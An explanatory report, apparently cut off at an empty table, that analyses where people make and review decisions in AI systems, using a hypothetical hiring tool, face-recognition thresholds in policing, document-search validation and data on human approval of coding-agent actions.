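# Required points of human intervention in AI systems: where people must act and what they must know

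## Where people act in an AI system, and why it depends on them

An AI system is software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. People choose what the software is for, which data it learns from, which settings it runs on and what happens to its outputs. Laws and guidelines on AI often ask for a "human in the loop", a phrase that doesn't distinguish between these choices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields that gave the person different jobs. In aviation, people watched automated controls to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, they authorised the consequential actions. In machine learning, they gave feedback that a model kept learning from. An AI agent is a program that carries out many steps towards a goal on its own, and someone who uses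 one today may have all three jobs at once, in addition to the work they wanted the agent for.

### Who acts, and where

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system or puts it on the market. The deploying organisation uses the system under its own authority. The European Union's AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, calls them the "provider" and the "deployer", as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. In this report, an operator is a person who configures or runs the system, reviews its outputs or acts on them. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, deployers, importers, distributors and the other regulated parties. An affected person is someone whose job, money, health or liberty depends on an output, often without having used the system.

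An intervention point is a place in the design, setup or use of an AI system where a person's decision shapes the result or can change it. The definition is deliberately wide, covering both the reviewer who overrules a score and the manager who decided months earlier what score was good enough. It also extends past release because, as Baum and Laux (2026) explain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a deploying organisation sets up, uses and inspects a system when the developer's product is already in operation. The same work can therefore be design for the deploying organisation and operation for the developer.

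Organisations often leave it unclear where people should intervene in an AI system. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) defines human-in-the-loop work as explicit roles, decision authority and intervention points across a system's whole life, and argues that existing guidance is rarely that specific. The study draws on the diaries of two engineers who worked on a software company's customer-support chatbot, and on interviews with eight AI experts. The first prototype drew its answers from the company's manuals, which frequently differed from how support staff solved problems in practice. The engineers then rebuilt the chatbot around procedures that people had written, and gave support staff a web page for updating topics, logging questions the chatbot could not resolve and tracking gaps in its coverage. This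 let support staff apply knowledge they already had. The case is a fairly concrete example of an intervention point, but one chatbot and eight interviews cannot establish how common the problem is.

### An invented example: scoring job applications

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and scores each one from 0 to 100. An employer that receives 2,000 applications a month buys the tool and sets a cut-off score of 70. In a typical month, 200 applications reach the cut-off. A recruiter reads those 200, the shortlist, and decides whom to interview. The other 1,800 applicants get an automatic rejection.

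The software company is the developer, the employer is the deploying organisation, and the applicants are the affected persons. The operators are the manager who set the cut-off and the recruiter who reads the shortlist. The recruiter never sees nine out of ten applications, though the employer would probably name the recruiter as the human in the process. For the applicants whose applications the recruiter never sees, the last human decision was the manager's choice of 70 as the cut-off, made before they applied.

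Real employers seem to misread their own arrangements in much the same way. *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines automated decision-making as a system making a decision without meaningful human involvement, and decision support as a system only helping a human decision-maker. The main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, was that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on automated decision-making. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. The invented tool suggests how an employer could honestly believe this. A person does decide about the shortlist, and it is easy to forget that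 the shortlist is a small part of what the tool produces.

### IEEE's argument for specifying the operator's part

The most explicit argument that AI systems depend on people at such points comes from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, in the chapter on law of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019). "Almost all current applications" of AI in legal systems, the chapter holds, need human mediation after design and development, as do those in most other fields, and this will likely stay true for the near future. It names five forms of mediation and leaves the list open. Applied to the hiring tool, they are:

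- the decision whether to use the system for a given purpose (should software rank applicants for this job at all?);
- the choice of training data (whose past applications, with what outcomes, does the tool learn from?);
- the settings that govern the results (the cut-off of 70);
- the method of validating results (does anyone read a sample of the 1,800 rejections?);
- the interpretation and application of results (what does the recruiter take a score of 84 to mean?).

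Including training data among decisions that come after development makes more sense in light of electronic discovery, the search through masses of documents for evidence in a lawsuit. *A 'principled' artificial intelligence could improve justice*, an earlier article by Economou, the head of a discovery firm, treats choosing data to train the search software as the operators' decision, along with choosing experts and quality checks. When an employer buys a ready-made hiring tool, the developer has usually chosen the data already, and the employer may not know what it was. So the five forms do not all fall to one person or even one organisation.

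From here IEEE argues to a duty. Spelled out, the steps are these:

1. A system's results are a function of all its components.
2. The human operator is one of those components.
3. So the system's effectiveness, and with it its trustworthiness, depends on the operator.
4. People who rely on the results need grounds for confidence in whatever the results depend on.
5. So somebody must specify what the operator has to do and to know.

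Patients and passengers trust surgeons and pilots because they must meet accreditation standards before they work. The IEEE chapter uses this comparison to argue that people also need grounds for confidence in those who operate AI. In 2019 it found no such standards for people who apply AI in legal systems, and found that lawyers, correctional officers and police were mostly left to judge their own competence. It therefore asks developers to state the knowledge and skill that operators need, and operators to meet those requirements.

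How much the argument proves depends on what "function" means. The result can be written as *r = f(m, d, s, h)*, where *m* is the model, *d* the data, *s* the settings and *h* what the operator does while the system runs. The result depends on the operator's conduct only if different conduct, *h′*, would have changed it with everything else the same, so that *f(m, d, s, h) ≠ f(m, d, s, h′)*. An operator can be a component of the system without meeting this condition. If the employer tells the recruiter to invite the twenty highest scorers, for example, every recruiter who obeys produces the same list. People may then influence the result only through *s*, because somebody chose the cut-off. The argument's first two steps are true of nearly any system that includes a person, so showing how much that person matters requires evidence about the particular system.

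A case described by IEEE illustrates how an AI system's results can depend on the settings people choose. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, by comparing photographs of members of the US Congress with 25,000 police booking photos. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon replied that the testers had used a similarity threshold of 80%, and that it recommended 99% or more for police work. IEEE said that a police force using the service this way would be using it incompetently, but also criticized Amazon for not stating its guidance prominently and clearly. IEEE does not report how many false matches there would have been at 99%, so the case does not show how much the setting affected the results.

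The data on operators are better. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. When users showed novice-level knowledge of the task, 15% of sessions reached verified success, meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests. At intermediate level and above, 28 to 33% did. The comparison held constant the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the user's broad occupation. The gap is large, but it is probably not a clean measure of the difference expertise makes, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert.

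The conclusion that the operator's role must be specified because results depend on it is more open to objection. If results vary with the operator, one remedy is to tell operators what to do and make sure they can do it. Another is to take decisions away from operators so that results vary less. IEEE itself recommends some of this, saying that developers should restrict functions by the operator's level of expertise and build in warnings and shut-downs. The argument therefore supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, that the operator's role should be either specified or reduced until little depends on it. Which is better depends on the intervention point, and many developers have recently been choosing to reduce the role.

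### Three senses of "required"

Calling human intervention "required" can mean that the system produces no result without it, that the system runs without it but is unsafe, or that the law demands it. People easily confuse these claims, but an argument for one is not an argument for the others.

Baum and Laux most precisely define when a system needs a person to produce a result. A person is "in the loop" of a decision process if the process cannot generate an effective output without that person's contribution. They compare this person to a gate. Someone who can stop or alter an output that would otherwise take effect is more like a switch, because the process runs whether or not they act. They define an overseer separately, as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce the risks. A person who has to click "approve"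 on every output is therefore in the loop but may not be an overseer.

The hiring tool can be varied so that each kind of requirement holds alone.

Suppose the software holds back each month's shortlist until the recruiter presses a release button, and the recruiter always presses it without looking. The system depends on the recruiter to release the shortlist, but removing the button would leave no applicant worse off. Pressing it also wouldn't count legally as human involvement, because the ICO expects that involvement to be meaningful and active, not a token gesture, as DLA Piper reports.

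The 1,800 rejections go out without anyone's involvement. If the tool has learned to mark down people who took several years off to raise children, the scores will still look normal, the shortlist will still look good, and the recruiter will have no reason to suspect anything. Only somebody who reads a sample of the rejected applications is likely to notice. If the employer is in a country with no law on automated hiring, this reader is necessary for safety even though neither the software nor the law requires one.

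The law may require human review even where it would not make a system safer. Suppose a job is open only to licensed nurses, and a hiring tool rejects applicants who are not on the official register. The register is accurate, and the employer's tests have never found a mistaken rejection. Having a person check each rejection would add nothing to safety, so the tool does not wait for one. The law might still give each rejected applicant the right to have a person consider the case. Lawmakers can have reasons for this other than error rates. IEEE, for example, recommends that anyone whose legal outcome an AI system affects should be able to appeal to a competent person, and argues that people will distrust automated decisions that lack a human component.

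In IEEE's claim, "require" can mean that people are necessary for a system to produce output or that they are necessary for it to be safe. Somebody has to choose a purpose, some data and some settings, or there is no system to run. The hiring tool will send out rejections for years without anyone checking them, so validation is necessary for safety but not for output. Interpretation is necessary for some outputs but not others. The recruiter has to read the shortlist before anyone gets an interview, but nobody has to interpret a score of 40 for the rejection to go out. IEEE's conclusion is about trust, so it depends on people being necessary for safety, and showing that a system cannot run without them does not show that they make it safer.

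### Does "almost all" still hold in 2026?

The IEEE chapter's "almost all" is an observation without a count. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to providing one for recent agents. It surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work, and about 93% served human users rather than other software. The teams interviewed had often kept their systems this way on purpose, giving up some capability in return for control.

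These figures fit IEEE's claim well enough, but the respondents came largely through the researchers' own events and professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Having a human user also doesn't guarantee a human check, because a customer who receives an agent's answer may have no means of telling whether it is right.

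Counting single actions gives a lower figure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls, the individual operations that agents carry out through Anthropic's models, such as running code or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, with a share of 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications and could not see any human review that took place later in a customer's process, so the true share may be higher.

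The same report found that people intervene differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. With experience, then, users more often gave up approval, which an output needs before it can take effect, and relied on a veto, the power to stop something that will otherwise go ahead.

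At that time Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but this changed in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In October the company announced that it would extend this arrangement to most of its Claude apps. Users had needed to approve each action only because the software was set to wait for their approval.

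Anthropic's case for doing so rests on safety. Users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts, but most of those were probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one plainly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt during a coding session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered fifty or more prompts stopped only about 5%. Anthropic sells the product, so it had reason to favor this result. The testers also worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, and people protecting their own projects might do better. But they would have to do much better to match the automated check, so the claim that the system is unsafe without a person's approval now looks weak for routine commands.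 For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still advises users to review the actions themselves.

The change left other human controls in place, and these are at least as important for IEEE's argument. Users who accepted nearly every command rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. Administrators can still switch off the automated check for their organisation or add rules for actions it must never allow. People set these advance limits before the system runs and can revise them afterwards. In the 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic attributed about 70% of planning decisions (what to build, which approach to take, what counts as finished) to the user, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

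The software made about 30% of the planning decisions. The analysis also left out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, and people presumably decide less in those. So "almost all" is true if it means that somebody chose a purpose and set limits for nearly every system in use. If it means that people approve or interpret each output, it was never true for the 1,800 rejected applicants in the hiring example and is no longer true for coding agents.

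If the employer replaces the hiring tool with an agent that scores the applications, writes to the candidates and books the interviews, the recruiter no longer reads the shortlist. Someone still has to decide which job to fill, what makes a good candidate, where to set the cut-off and what the agent may not do without asking. Mistakes in these decisions affect more people than the recruiter's mistakes did. A careless reading of one application denies one person an interview, while a badly chosen cut-off applies to 2,000 people a month until someone reviews it.

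## Decisions made before use: purpose, data and settings

In the hiring example, the manager's cut-off rejects 1,800 applications a month before the recruiter sees them, so the recruiter's skill makes no difference to those applicants. Earlier decisions limit every later reviewer in a similar way. Someone has already decided to use the system for this purpose, chosen the data, set the thresholds and picked a way to check the results. People often make these decisions without noticing, because software comes with default settings and a system already in use keeps running until somebody stops it.

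### Whether to use the system at all

Managers in the deploying organisation usually decide whether to use an AI system, and the people who later handle its outputs can seldom reopen that decision. Economou describes a Wisconsin case in which a judge sentenced a man to six years in prison based partly on a risk score. The defendant could not examine the secret algorithm, and nobody presented independent evidence that it worked. The judge could have ignored the score, but had little means of telling whether it deserved any weight. Whoever brought the software into the courts should have established that before judges used it.

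The purpose also determines how much harm an error does. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives a similarity score of 95 as an example for checking identities and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos, where a wrong name does little harm. If a customer later puts the same software to a more serious use, the old setting may remain in place.

Keeping existing software is also a decision, and probably the easiest one to miss. British police search about 19 million custody photographs, which are taken of people held at police stations, in the Police National Database. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database ran version 5.5 of its face-matching software when the vendor, Cognitec, had already released 5.9. Cognitec said the upgrades had improved accuracy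 and significantly reduced bias. Cognitec has a commercial interest in saying so, but whoever kept version 5.5 was still choosing its error rates over those of later versions, perhaps without comparing them.

### Training data and input data

The developer usually chooses the data a model learns from, while the deploying organisation and its operators choose the data they apply it to. A reviewer who relies on the same data may be unable to see that either choice was bad. IEEE gives the example of a city council that uses an algorithm to allocate policing, built on arrest rates instead of actual crime rates. Police tend to make more arrests where they patrol more, so a reviewer who checks the algorithm's recommendations against arrest records will find that they match. To notice the problem, the reviewer would need a different source, such as a survey of victims.

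A face search has two inputs, the photograph of the unknown person (the probe image) and the collection to search. AWS's customers build their own collections, and AWS warns that larger ones are more likely to contain two people who look alike. In Britain, police inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and that some users had uploaded probe images that were blurred or showed several faces. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the inspectors' November 2026 report.

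A poor probe image weakens every later check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the arrest of Christopher Gatlin, whom police identified from a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. An officer comparing Gatlin with that photograph could see a resemblance, but the image probably lacked the detail that would have ruled him out. AWS recommends that customers set rules for acceptable images and check random samples of what users upload. CNIL's *Using an AI system in production* (2022), a checklist from the French data protection regulator, includes a related question about whether the organisation keeps checking that data collected in real use match the training and validation data.

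### Thresholds and the Rekognition test

Amazon's Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer decides whether the faces show the same person by setting a threshold, having people judge the pairs, or both. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Reviewers can correct false matches but not missed ones, because they never see pairs that score below the threshold.

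The American Civil Liberties Union's 2018 test on members of Congress produced its 28 false matches at a threshold of 80%, which was Rekognition's default. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reports that the testers left that setting unchanged and spent $12.33 in total. They searched 25,000 arrest photographs for all 535 members, and the error rate depends on what one divides by:

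- Per person searched: 28 / 535 ≈ 5.2%.
- Per comparison: 28 / (535 × 25,000) = 28 / 13,375,000, or about 2 in a million.

Even a very low false-match rate per comparison can produce many false matches in a database search, which consists of thousands or millions of comparisons. If each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match and the database holds *N* photographs, a search for someone who isn't in it produces about *Np* false matches. At the test's rate, that is 0.05 for 25,000 photographs and about 40 for 19 million, the size of the British database. Real searches wouldn't follow this exactly, because the rate varies with the software, the threshold and the faces.

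The 5% rate depends on the size of the database, so it misleads people who take it for a fixed property of the software. With 1,000 photographs, it would have been about 0.2%. For a passport gate that compares each traveller with a single photograph, 5% would overstate the chance of a false match by a factor of 25,000. The rate also differed between groups. Snow reports that people of color made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, so roughly 10% of those members were falsely matched, compared with 4% of the others.

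An officer looking at a reported match needs to know the probability that it is wrong, and neither rate gives that. The probability depends partly on how often the people searched for are in the database. Figures from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, published in 2026 by POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, show how much it can differ from the false positive rate. Ten of 2,077 alerts were false, or about 0.5%, but the published false positive rate was 0.0003%, evidently because it was calculated from all the faces scanned.

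Amazon replied in a blog post, excerpted in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018). It defended 80% as the default confidence threshold for general use and said that a person should review any match in police work. Amazon had not always recommended 99% to police. An earlier Amazon post had described a police use with a threshold of 85%, according to *About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group. After the test, a spokesperson recommended at least 95% on the same day that the company's blog recommended 99%.

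The sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, used no threshold. Its system returned the five most similar faces, however low their scores. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined* reported that Amazon had not directly trained the investigators, yet said that ignoring the 99% advice was not irresponsible use. The sheriff's office had a reasonable case for its choice. It treated results as leads, barred enforcement action based on a lead alone, and had recorded a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. But such a system returns five faces even when the right person is not in the database. POGO compares this with an identity parade, where good practice is to warn the witness that the suspect may be absent.

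IEEE blamed both Amazon and any police force that used Rekognition as the testers did, and the history of the advice makes Amazon's share of the blame look larger. The developer chooses the default setting, which applies unless the customer changes it. A force that left the threshold at 80% might never have learned that it could change it, and a force that looked for guidance could have found three different numbers.

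### Police face searches in 2025 and 2026

Amazon stopped police use of its facial recognition feature in June 2020, at first for one year, as ITPro's *Amazon halts police use of its facial recognition tech* reported. The service terms that AWS updated in May 2026 still bar police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. Under the same terms, law enforcement agencies that use it in such investigations must have a trained person independently examine the evidence before any action that could affect someone's civil liberties, and must publicly disclose their use. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* now recommends a threshold of 99% for public safety, accepts 80% for personal photo collections, and warns that even a score of 99% doesn't guarantee a match.

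Police still widely use facial recognition software, and a recent British case shows who sets the threshold for a match and what they weigh. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the case from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, that the national database's software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

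The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month, so the change would mean potential matches in roughly 3,500 searches instead of 14,000. These counts don't show which threshold was better, because they don't separate correct matches from wrong ones. The effect on particular groups is clearer from the laboratory's false positive rates at a lower threshold, quoted in a press article in the AI Incident Database. These rates measure how often a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns a candidate. The rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

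The Home Office replied that a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every potential match, and that police must find other evidence before acting. It also said it had bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. Review surely removes many false matches, but the threshold determines who comes up for review. If innocent Black women come up far more often than innocent white men, reviewers would have to reject almost every false match to keep the harm equal. In November 2026 the inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a result was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it.

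Hardly anyone outside the police could have questioned the choice of threshold. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which setting was in use. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not hear about the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Publishing a threshold is easy. The government table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* has a column for it and lists 0.64 for sessions at the port of Holyhead.

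In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen in June. In some of these cases, police treated a candidate match as an identification. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes officers who considered search results sufficient grounds for arrest. A federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated AI match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the complaint, the police department's own policy already treated matches only as leads.

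### Validation: a document search that misses half

Validation means finding out how well a system does its intended job. People easily overlook the choice of method because nearly every method produces a number, but that number may not measure what matters.

In a lawsuit, the lawyers or a specialist firm usually decide how to check a search for relevant documents. IEEE defines two measures for this: recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found, and precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant. Suppose a search goes through a million documents and selects 10,000, of which 9,000 are relevant. A lawyer checks the 990,000 discarded documents and finds that 1% are relevant. That is 9,900 documents, more than the 9,000 relevant ones the search selected, so it isn't safe to stop just because 99% of the discarded documents are irrelevant.

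| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded documents that are irrelevant | 980,100 / 990,000 | 99% |
| All documents sorted correctly | 989,100 / 1,000,000 | 98.9% |
| Precision | 9,000 / 10,000 | 90% |
| Recall | 9,000 / 18,900 | 48% |

The lawyer can avoid this mistake by knowing which total to divide by. When relevant documents are rare, a small percentage of a huge discard pile can outnumber everything the search found, so the lawyer has to convert the percentage into a count and compare it with the 9,000 relevant documents found. IEEE reports that some systems in independent studies reached 80% on both measures. To reach 80% recall here, the search could miss only 2,250 relevant documents, so almost 99.8% of the discard pile would have to be irrelevant.

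The lawyer also needs to know how far to trust a sample, since nobody will read all 990,000 documents. If 1% of the pile is relevant, a random sample of 100 will contain no relevant documents about 37% of the time, and the lawyer may conclude that the search missed nothing. A sample of 1,500 is much better, but if it contains 15 relevant documents, recall could still be anywhere from about 36% to 62%, at 95% confidence.

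IEEE warns of this failure, in which an operator who is weak in statistics overestimates the system's accuracy and stops looking for facts. Economou is more optimistic, arguing that everyone can understand that 80% accuracy is better than 50%. But higher accuracy is better only if "accuracy" measures what the lawyer needs. In the example, a search that discarded all million documents would sort 98.1% of them correctly while finding none of the relevant ones. An employer who judges the hiring tool by the quality of its shortlist makes a similar mistake, because a good shortlist is evidence of precision but not of how many good applicants were among the 1,800 rejected.

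### How development teams make these decisions

There is little research on how people make such decisions while they build a system. The study by Suksakul and colleagues of a customer-support chatbot is useful for both its method and its findings. After the project, the two engineers separately wrote their diaries of it using its logs and records, then reviewed each other's entries. A third researcher and an outside expert checked the result. The researchers found the eight interviewees through their own networks, and each had at least three years' experience with AI applications in organisations. The researchers labelled passages from the diaries and interviews with about 2,300 codes and merged these over five rounds into four themes: authority, repeated refinement, practical constraints and collaboration.

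The study found that people often negotiated who would decide based on expertise and confidence in the system's output, rather than job titles. Teams knowingly gave up some rigour in their data work to save time. Because human evaluation was slow, they used it selectively, mostly when automatic measures disagreed with how the system seemed to perform in practice. If people look closely only when a number seems doubtful, they are unlikely to re-examine a reassuring one, such as the 99% clean rate for the discard pile.

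The engineers were describing their own project, and the study did not measure whether any decision improved the chatbot, so its findings are better evidence of how teams make such decisions than of how to make them well. The findings suggest that an organisation chart is a poor guide to who set a threshold or accepted a dataset. Suksakul and colleagues found that teams relied on documentation to keep their decisions traceable. When authority shifts this much, a note written at the time may be the only reliable record of who decided.

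## Approval, veto and later review while the system runs

While the hiring tool is running, a recruiter might have to approve each rejection before it is sent, have a day to veto it, or review a batch of last month's rejections to see what went wrong. An employer could call any of these "human review", but they give a wrongly rejected applicant very different chances of an interview.

### Taking the person away

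Baum and Laux's definition of a person "in the loop" can also be used to test whether a process contains an approval step. It contains one if no output would take effect without the person.

A person is "on the loop" if two conditions hold. First, the process must produce an effective output in every default run, where nobody outside the process steps in. Second, there must be at least one possible run in which this person prevents, changes or overrides the output, or alters the process itself. An assistant who gets a copy of every rejection but cannot stop one or influence later ones meets only the first condition, so the assistant is neither in the loop nor on it.

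The test applies to the process as a whole. Suppose the recruiter has a day to stop any rejection, and stops one. That applicant got an interview only because of the recruiter, but the tool would have kept rejecting people if the recruiter had been on holiday. An employer therefore can't prove that the recruiter is in the loop by pointing to that applicant.

The definitions fit less well when software refers only some cases to a person. If the hiring tool held candidates scoring between 60 and 80 for the recruiter and decided the rest itself, only some outputs would need the recruiter, so neither definition would describe the whole process. Treating the borderline cases as a separate process avoids this problem. Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on where the boundaries of a process are drawn. This gives an employer some room to draw them in its own favour, for instance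 around the shortlist alone.

### Veto, later review and advance limits

Baum and Laux divide correction from outside the process into three modes. In the synchronous mode, a person can veto an output before it takes effect. In the asynchronous mode, a person later reviews logs or past cases and changes how the system treats future ones. The anticipatory mode corresponds to setting limits in advance.

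| Kind of intervention | Baum and Laux's term | If the person is absent | Can it change an output the person is looking at? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | In the loop | Nothing takes effect | Yes |
| Veto | On the loop, synchronous | Every output takes effect | Yes |
| Later review | On the loop, asynchronous | Every output takes effect, and faults persist | No, only future ones |
| Advance limits | On the loop, anticipatory | The system keeps running under the old rules | No, only the range of possible outputs |

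A person can veto an output until it takes effect, however long that takes, and any check after that is later review. If the employer holds all rejections until Friday and lets the recruiter pull some out, the recruiter has a veto and up to a week to use it. A recruiter who reads the rejections ten minutes after the tool sends them is doing later review.

Baum and Laux regard veto and later review as differing only in delay, since in both a person sees what the system did and reacts. The difference is bigger for the person affected. A recruiter's veto can stop the current applicant's rejection, while later review helps only future applicants unless the employer also reopens old cases.

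With advance limits, people ask whether the rules are tight enough, not whether a particular rejection was right. Every design choice restricts what a system can do later, so Baum and Laux set three conditions to distinguish advance limits from ordinary design. The limits must apply to a process in live use, they must be meant for a particular setting, and people must be able to revise them after seeing how the system behaves. The employer's cut-off of 70 is an advance limit if the manager can look at the results and change it, but it would be ordinary design if the software company had fixed it permanently for all its customers.

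Later review often needs different people from a veto. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from radiology. A radiologist can correct an error in the AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer checks results across many patients for drift (a change in the model's performance over time) and may retrain the model. A compliance officer can use patients' reports to order the retraining. The radiologist might correct every faulty report and still not notice that faults are becoming more common, because the trend shows only in the totals.

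### A break in the ten-level scale

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published an influential ten-level scale of automation in 2000 that describes these arrangements. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only once a person has approved it. At level 6 it goes ahead by itself unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.

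The move from level 5 to level 6 is one of nine steps on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the kind of role the person has, because approval becomes a veto. If the recruiter is ill for a week, rejections pile up at level 5 and applicants hear nothing, whereas at level 6 the rejections all go out, including the mistaken ones. An organisation may see the move only as a way to save the recruiter some clicking and overlook that rejections now go out even when nobody checks them.

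This holds only if the recruiter reads what needs approval. A recruiter who approves everything unread at level 5 lets through the same mistakes as one who is absent at level 6. The two levels differ in what happens when the recruiter does nothing, so requiring approval does not protect against careless approval.

There is arguably a second break one level higher, which the scale also does not mark. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, so by Baum and Laux's criterion the person's role changes from veto to later review. The scale is still useful for ordering systems by how much authority the machine has, and Baum and Laux offer their categories as an addition to it.

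### A sign-off, a silent watcher and a car

A manager who routinely signs every batch of rejections is in the loop, like the recruiter with the release button, if the rejections cannot go out unsigned. If they would go out anyway, the signature has no effect and the manager is not in the loop. Baum and Laux think this distinction matters for reading EU law, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation seems to require a person in the decision process, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight.

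A watcher who could intervene but never has makes no causal difference to any output so far. Baum and Laux nevertheless hold that such a person may be doing the job well, because they would have vetoed a defective output, and that possibility lets others rely on the outputs that passed. But a vigilant watcher of a faultless system and a watcher who is asleep both leave a record of no interventions. Telling them apart requires knowing of an error that the watcher had the chance to catch.

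A single system can combine several kinds of human intervention, as Baum and Laux's car does. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for that decision. It chooses its own route round traffic unless the driver overrides it, which gives the driver a veto over routing. In an emergency it brakes by itself, too fast for any driver to correct, but if the driver can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within a range fixed by law, the driver can set limits on braking in advance. A statement that this car "has a human in the loop" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the decision.

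Baum and Laux see a conflict in having the same driver operate and supervise the car. Someone who must act for a process to work is part of that process, and may lose the distance needed to judge it. Where no second person is available on the spot, Baum and Laux suggest having an independent overseer review overall patterns or compliance, or having the system show where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

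### Judging independently or through the system

Two people with the same power to stop an output may not be equally good checks on it. Baum and Laux call an arrangement complementary if the person could have reached the same judgment without the system. For example, a judge who sees a risk score also has the law, the facts of the case and an impression of the defendant. In a hybrid arrangement, the person's judgment depends on what the system shows. Their example is a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display and sees otherwise invisible tissue boundaries.

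A person's control over a system is a matter of degree and can shift over time. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor who uses software that warns when patients are deteriorating. The doctor can override the software's priorities and change its alarm thresholds, but has also gradually learned from it what a dangerous course looks like, and still judges patients that way when overriding it. If the software consistently misses some kind of decline, the doctor may have stopped looking for it too.

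Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could *in principle* have formed the same judgment independently. That seems too lenient for checking the system. The recruiter could form an independent view of any application by reading it, but with a score of 84 at the top of the page, the recruiter may read the rest as support for the score. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed people's decisions and sometimes made them worse. For a good check, the reviewer must actually judge independently. One fairly simple way to arrange this is to record the reviewer's judgment before showing the system's.

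### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its app to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. A physician approves the early prescriptions, reviews the next ones after they are issued, and eventually checks only a sample. Published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different intervals.

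| Stage | Account in ABC News | Account in ASCO AI in Oncology | Kind of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
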